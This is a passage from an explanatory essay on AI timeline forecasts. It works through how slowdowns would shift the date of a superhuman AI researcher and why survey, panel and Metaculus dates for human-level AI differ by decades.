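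Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project disagree less than their wording suggests. If "likely" means 60% and "under 50%" means 45%, they would prepare for 2027 in much the same way. Both disagree more with Naam, who doubts that AI is close to doing AI research without people.

### How a pause changes the date

The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but there may be one. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express.

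Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a SAR arriving in 2027 at 60% if nobody slows down, and the chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that at 30%. Her overall chance for 2027 is 42% (0.7 × 0.6). Someone who says 60% could agree with her completely about what is technically possible and disagree only about politics. Mowshowitz does not specify whether his figure for 2027 allows for a slowdown, so part of his disagreement with the AI Futures Project may also be about politics.

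The type of slowdown matters as much as its length. Suppose a SAR needs four more years of progress at the old pace, AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and the extra speed from AI doubles after each year's worth of progress. Those four years' worth of progress would take about seven, five, three and two months, or 17 months in all. If every leading company stopped completely for six months, the SAR would arrive after 23 months. If they kept working but held progress at today's pace, it would arrive after 28 months.

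A limit on speed can delay the milestone more than a pause does, because it prevents the acceleration that would shorten the later steps. Neither the limit nor the pause changes how much progress a SAR requires. A real pause might also delay the milestone by less than the pause's length, since companies could keep buying chips and planning experiments, and then move faster when it ended.

Partial pauses may have little effect. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, most of the computing power went to its other models. A pause by one company alone delays the first SAR only if that company would have built it first.

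### What to watch in 2027

OpenAI's figures for its own work would be the best test of Naam's view. If the 80% horizon of 16 minutes doubled every four months, it would pass two hours by October 2027. If it were only about half an hour by then, Naam would look right, provided OpenAI had kept the same method and similar tasks. If it had risen to several hours, he would lose most of his case against an early SAR.

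Benchmark scores can show whether Anthropic's acceleration lasts. Forecasting AI Futures puts the company's earlier growth at about 15.5 points a year on the capabilities index, so growing 1.9 times as fast would add about 29 points in 2027. A return to about 15 points a year would suggest that the company had been catching up or had made a one-off jump. Similar acceleration at OpenAI and Google would suggest a general cause. If the feedback is strong, the pace should keep rising, and a pace that stayed at 1.9 times the earlier one would be evidence that research is getting harder about as fast as AI's help is growing.

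If companies slow their hiring and investment, continued progress at the new pace would support METR's explanation, while slower progress would support Imas and Garicano's.

The work that people at AI companies still do would be more direct evidence. METR found no major training task that AI had carried out independently by October 2026. If AI carries out several such tasks by the middle of 2027 and chooses the experiments itself, the AI Futures Project's dates will be much more credible. If companies are still competing to hire researchers in December, and those researchers still choose most of the projects, a SAR has probably not arrived.

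A company could test this by letting AI run one research team's work for a month, with no human making decisions, and asking METR to compare the results with those of an ordinary team. Without such a trial, outsiders would have to guess whether a company would choose AI over its researchers. Anthropic has kept the most informative evidence private.

If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) or a substantial slowdown, that will be only weak evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast. If the group gave a SAR in 2027 a 60% chance and another forecaster gave it 5%, the absence of a SAR would be only 2.4 times as likely under the other forecast, whereas its arrival would be twelve times as likely under the group's.

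## Why do experts' dates for human-level AI differ by decades?

The AI Futures Project expects AI that could replace the best AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Six months before that forecast, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050, and AI researchers have given 2098 for when machines will be able to do every occupation. These people are partly forecasting different events, and they answered differently worded questions at different times. But some of the gap would remain even if they all forecast the same event on the same day.

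### The main estimates

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the newest answers in December 2024 but did not publish the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the dates those researchers gave. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel in April and May 2026. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus can update their answers to two standing questions at any time, and the table gives the medians from the site's question list in late July 2026.

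| Who answered, and when | What has to arrive | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | HLMI: unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Same survey | Machines able to do every occupation | 2116 |
| 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| Same survey | Machines able to do every occupation | 2098 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
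| Superforecasters on the same panel | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system that passes four set tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | A "general AI system", with harder tests that include robotics | October 2032 |

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Without the assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so the median date would be some years later.

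The panel's date is also surprisingly late, eight years after the date from the latest researcher survey. The panel answered 16 months after that survey and its definition leaves out physical work, both of which should make its date earlier. The two groups contain different people, but the wording may also be responsible, because the panel had to think about occupations.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, meaning machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Researchers now give a similar date for machines that can do everything better than any person.

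### Every task or every occupation

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and 56 years later in the December 2024 survey. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so this gap could arise without anyone contradicting themselves.

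The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the later date includes the time firms need to deploy the technology. The survey's wording doesn't support this, because Grace and colleagues asked when occupations would become fully automatable, not when employers would automate them.

According to Portfolio, the people who ran the surveys say they don't know why the gap is so large. One plausible reason is that the questions bring different examples to mind. A researcher who thinks about occupations may picture a nurse or a plumber and wonder what it would take to replace that person completely. "Every task" is more abstract, and the researcher may judge it by the tasks they have recently seen AI do.

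The 2023 answers suggest that asking about occupations rather than HLMI lengthens the whole forecast by a roughly constant factor. Researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, waits of 4 and 24 years. For occupations, the waits were 14 and 93 years, or about 3.5 and 3.9 times as long. The wording therefore matters most to planners who rely on the median dates, which differ by nearly seventy years. The 10% dates, used to plan for early arrival, differ by ten.

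### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

In the 2023 survey, the date by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 50% chance of arriving was 17 years later when AI Impacts asked for the probability of HLMI by given years than when it asked for the year in which HLMI would reach given probabilities. According to the *FAQ* on its methods, AI Impacts randomly assigns each person one form of question and uses that form throughout. The two groups should therefore hold the same views on average, so the form of the question caused the difference.

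Most respondents probably have no settled forecast in mind and work out an answer on the spot from the numbers in the question. Suppose a researcher is asked for the probability of human-level AI within 10, 20 and 50 years. Ten years sounds short for such a large change, so she says 10%, then 20% and 60% for the later dates. A straight line between her last two answers reaches 50% after about 42 years. If she is instead asked when the probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, she may say 5, 20 and 50 years. Her probability for human-level AI within 20 years is then 50% instead of 20%.

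The 2016 answers fit this explanation. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median answers for full automation of labour were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. Each figure is double the one before, so respondents seem more likely to have picked round numbers than to have calculated them.

The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. Answers to one form implied a date of about 2040, and answers to the other implied about 2057. If the survey had used only one form, the same population would have produced a headline date about seven years earlier or ten years later.

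### One imagined system

Forecasters who agree about everything that will happen can still give different dates for human-level AI if they define it differently. For example, they might all expect a company to build an AI system in 2030 that can do 92% of knowledge-work jobs as well as a good employee, including jobs its developers never trained it for. It still couldn't direct a film, lead a peace negotiation, or control a robot well enough to wire a house. By 2036 it would outperform leading professionals in every office job, and by 2045 it would also do all physical work better and more cheaply than people.

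*My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The news site Cybernews used a similar standard when it surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* defines AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training.

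| Definition | Date in the imagined history |
|---|---|
| Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs (*My AI Opinions*) | 2030 |
| A wide range of intellectual tasks at a well-trained person's level (Cybernews) | 2030 |
| Most economically valuable work, across many fields (RAND) | 2030 or later, depending on how much of that work is physical |
| Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation (the expert panel) | 2036 |
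| Every task, better and more cheaply (HLMI) | 2045 |
| Every occupation (AI Impacts) | 2045 |

Forecasters who foresaw this history perfectly would still give dates up to 15 years apart if they defined human-level AI differently. The gap is that large because capable robots arrive 15 years after office software in this history, and forecasters disagree about that delay. Someone who expects robots to follow office software within two years would give nearly the same date under every definition.

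Definitions that require AI to be in use also lead to later dates. *My AI Opinions* estimates this delay separately, as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the delay will be less than three years and a 50% chance that it will be less than ten.

The forecasts of 2027 that followed METR's report on Anthropic concern another event, the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* distinguishes this from AI that can do all digital tasks. Someone could consistently expect automated AI research in 2027 and HLMI many years later, but would have to explain why superhuman researchers would take so long to solve robotics.

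### Why the Metaculus date moved later

Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus users' estimates of the time until general AI fell from about 50 years to about five by 2025. But during 2025 and 2026, the Metaculus median date for "weakly general AI" moved later while benchmark scores rose.

Some of that movement may reflect only the passage of time. Suppose forecasters see a 29% chance of the event in any given year. The chance that it has still not happened after two years is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%, so the median is two years away. If a year passes without the event, the median is still two years away, so the forecast date has moved a year later even though nobody has changed their mind about the pace of progress.

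The resolution criterion could also make the forecast date later. A single system has to pass all four tests: a strict form of the Turing test, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, the mathematics section of a university entrance exam, and the old video game Montezuma's Revenge, with limits on how much the system can practise. Proving new theorems, for example, doesn't count towards a "yes". Companies have little commercial reason to arrange such tests, so a forecaster may think AI could already pass them but that nobody will show it before 2028.

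Some users may have become more doubtful. The median alone can't show which explanation matters most. Metaculus could find out by asking the same users when they think a system will be *able* to pass the tests, whether or not anyone runs them. If that date moved earlier while the official one moved later, the rules would explain the later official date.

The July median also predates OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and METR's report on Anthropic, so it doesn't show how Metaculus users reacted to either.

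### LeCun and Karpathy

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks most short forecasts assume the wrong technology. In September 2026 he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that a capable agent needs an internal model of the world to predict the effects of its actions and choose between plans. Children build one by watching and touching things. LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data by sight as a large language model gets from text. He also argues that a system that writes one word at a time will accumulate errors in long pieces of work.

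Robots' poor results in real homes support LeCun's argument about the physical world. His argument about accumulating errors looks weaker now that Alpöge and Claude have produced a 17-million-line proof that every checker accepted. He could reply that the checker, rather than the model, kept the errors out, but developers can give their systems checkers for much other work. Critics of his data argument point out that people who are blind from birth learn to reason well, so the quantity of visual data can't be what matters most.

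LeCun's claim is about methods and does not in itself imply a date. Many researchers agree with him that something is missing but don't expect a long wait. In the Cybernews survey, 52% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% thought it would arrive within five years or already exists (22% chose the latter). At least 18% of this small sample must therefore hold both views.

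Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, expects AGI in about ten years. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, he said that agents could not yet do an employee's job because they couldn't keep learning from experience, use computers well enough or handle enough kinds of input. He thought each of these problems was solvable but hard.

His experience with self-driving cars also taught him that reliability improves slowly. In his view, each extra "nine", from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same work. If each nine takes two years, a system that succeeds 90% of the time today needs eight years to reach 99.999%. This would explain why cars that drove well in demonstrations took so long to enter service as taxis.

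Karpathy's comparison is strongest for work in which one mistake can kill somebody. In most office work, a colleague or a program can catch a mistake before it does harm, so an employer may be satisfied with two nines, which on the same assumption are two years away. His estimate also assumes that each nine still takes about as long to achieve as it used to. Later nines could take less time if AI is speeding up AI research as much as METR believes.

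*My AI Opinions* gives further reasons to expect a longer wait. Developers have less training data for work at the top of the human range, and a shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow progress more than expected. Its median date for AGI is 2034, but it leaves a 25% chance that AGI will come after 2045, partly in case its whole framework for understanding AI is wrong.

Karpathy's estimate implies about 2035, which made him a sceptic among people who work on AI in San Francisco. It is still earlier than the researchers' date for HLMI and the panel's date for AGI. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, telling an AI conference that autumn that "Long timelines aren't what they used to be."

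### Who answers, and how long ago

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. For the December 2024 survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, down from 15% the year before. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts points out that another large survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%, so these rates are not unusually low.

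A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. To reduce this risk, AI Impacts hides the topic in its invitations and pays respondents. In 2023, it also compared respondents' backgrounds with those of people who hadn't replied, and found that most groups had answered at similar rates. But researchers with the same career and nationality can have very different beliefs about AI, so comparing backgrounds can't rule out a difference in views.

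In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion of the 2023 results, Paul Christiano considered how much it would distort the results if researchers who worry about AI were three times as likely to respond as those who don't. If 40% of respondents held a view, only about 20% of researchers would actually hold it.

The same reasoning applies to dates. Suppose half of the respondents expect HLMI by 2042, and researchers who expect it by then are twice as likely to answer as those who expect it later. Only a third of all researchers would then expect it by 2042, and the true median would be later. There is also a bias in the other direction. Leading AI companies publish less than they used to at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list, so their employees, many of whom expect human-level AI sooner than academics do, are probably under-represented. Nobody has measured either bias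 well enough to say which is larger.

Survey answers can also be out of date by the time they are published. AI Impacts' newest results were 21 months old at publication, and the respondents had not yet seen AI win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad or resolve a Millennium problem. It is hard to correct for this delay because opinions do not change at a steady rate. The date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but only another five years earlier in the next 14 months.

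Opinion among the forecasters most worried about AI shifted again in the autumn of 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that people who once feared rogue superintelligence in perhaps a decade now fear it in the next few years, and that some former doubters have partly changed their minds. Even the panel's answers from that spring came too early to reflect this shift. But the people Mother Jones describes belong to a small community that shares many premises, and METR's report was the most important new evidence for all of them, so their changes of mind are not independent.

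### When averaging helps

Averaging forecasts improves accuracy when people make independent errors about the same quantity. But forecasters of human-level AI often disagree about how progress works, and an average can hide that disagreement. In the 2016 survey, 29% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does research rapidly makes better AI, was likely to be broadly right, 21% put the chance at about even, and half thought it was unlikely.

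Suppose one camp expects such feedback and gives human-level AI a 90% chance by 2035, and stays at 90% after that. The other gives it a 10% chance by 2035, rising steadily to 90% by 2085. If the camps are the same size, their average reaches 50% in 2035. If only 30% of respondents belong to the first camp, it reaches 50% in 2049. The 50% date moves by 14 years even though each camp's forecast is the same in both cases, and neither camp thinks 2049 is especially likely.

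The averaged curve is still a reasonable statement of uncertainty for someone who can't choose between the camps. In the second case, it gives a 34% chance by 2035, which is a good reason to prepare early. Planning for 2049 based only on the curve's median would be a mistake. Choosing a method is difficult enough that AI Impacts (2024) published a separate report by Tom Adamczewski on how to analyse such forecasts.

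### What would remain under one definition

Some researchers have come close to holding the definition fixed. In an exercise described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public judged the same three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter, reports that the four groups gave fairly similar answers on average, but people within each group disagreed widely. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

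Even one person using one definition can be uncertain by decades. *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045, so the middle half of the probability spans 18 years. A shared definition would remove the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations, and most of the gap between forecasts for office work and for all work, but it would still leave a range of at least ten or twenty years.

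Much of that range comes from different beliefs about how AI will affect its own development. Suppose forecasters agree on how to define the milestone and agree that, in December 2026, it is 20 years away at the old pace of progress. A forecaster who thinks AI's help will disappear as research gets harder will say 2046. One who accepts METR's evidence and expects progress to stay 1.7 times as fast will say 2038. If she also expects AI's extra contribution to double after each year's worth of progress, the 20 years shrink to about 19 months, and she will say 2028. Chip shortages or slow experiments would probably prevent such smooth acceleration, but nobody knows how much they would slow progress.
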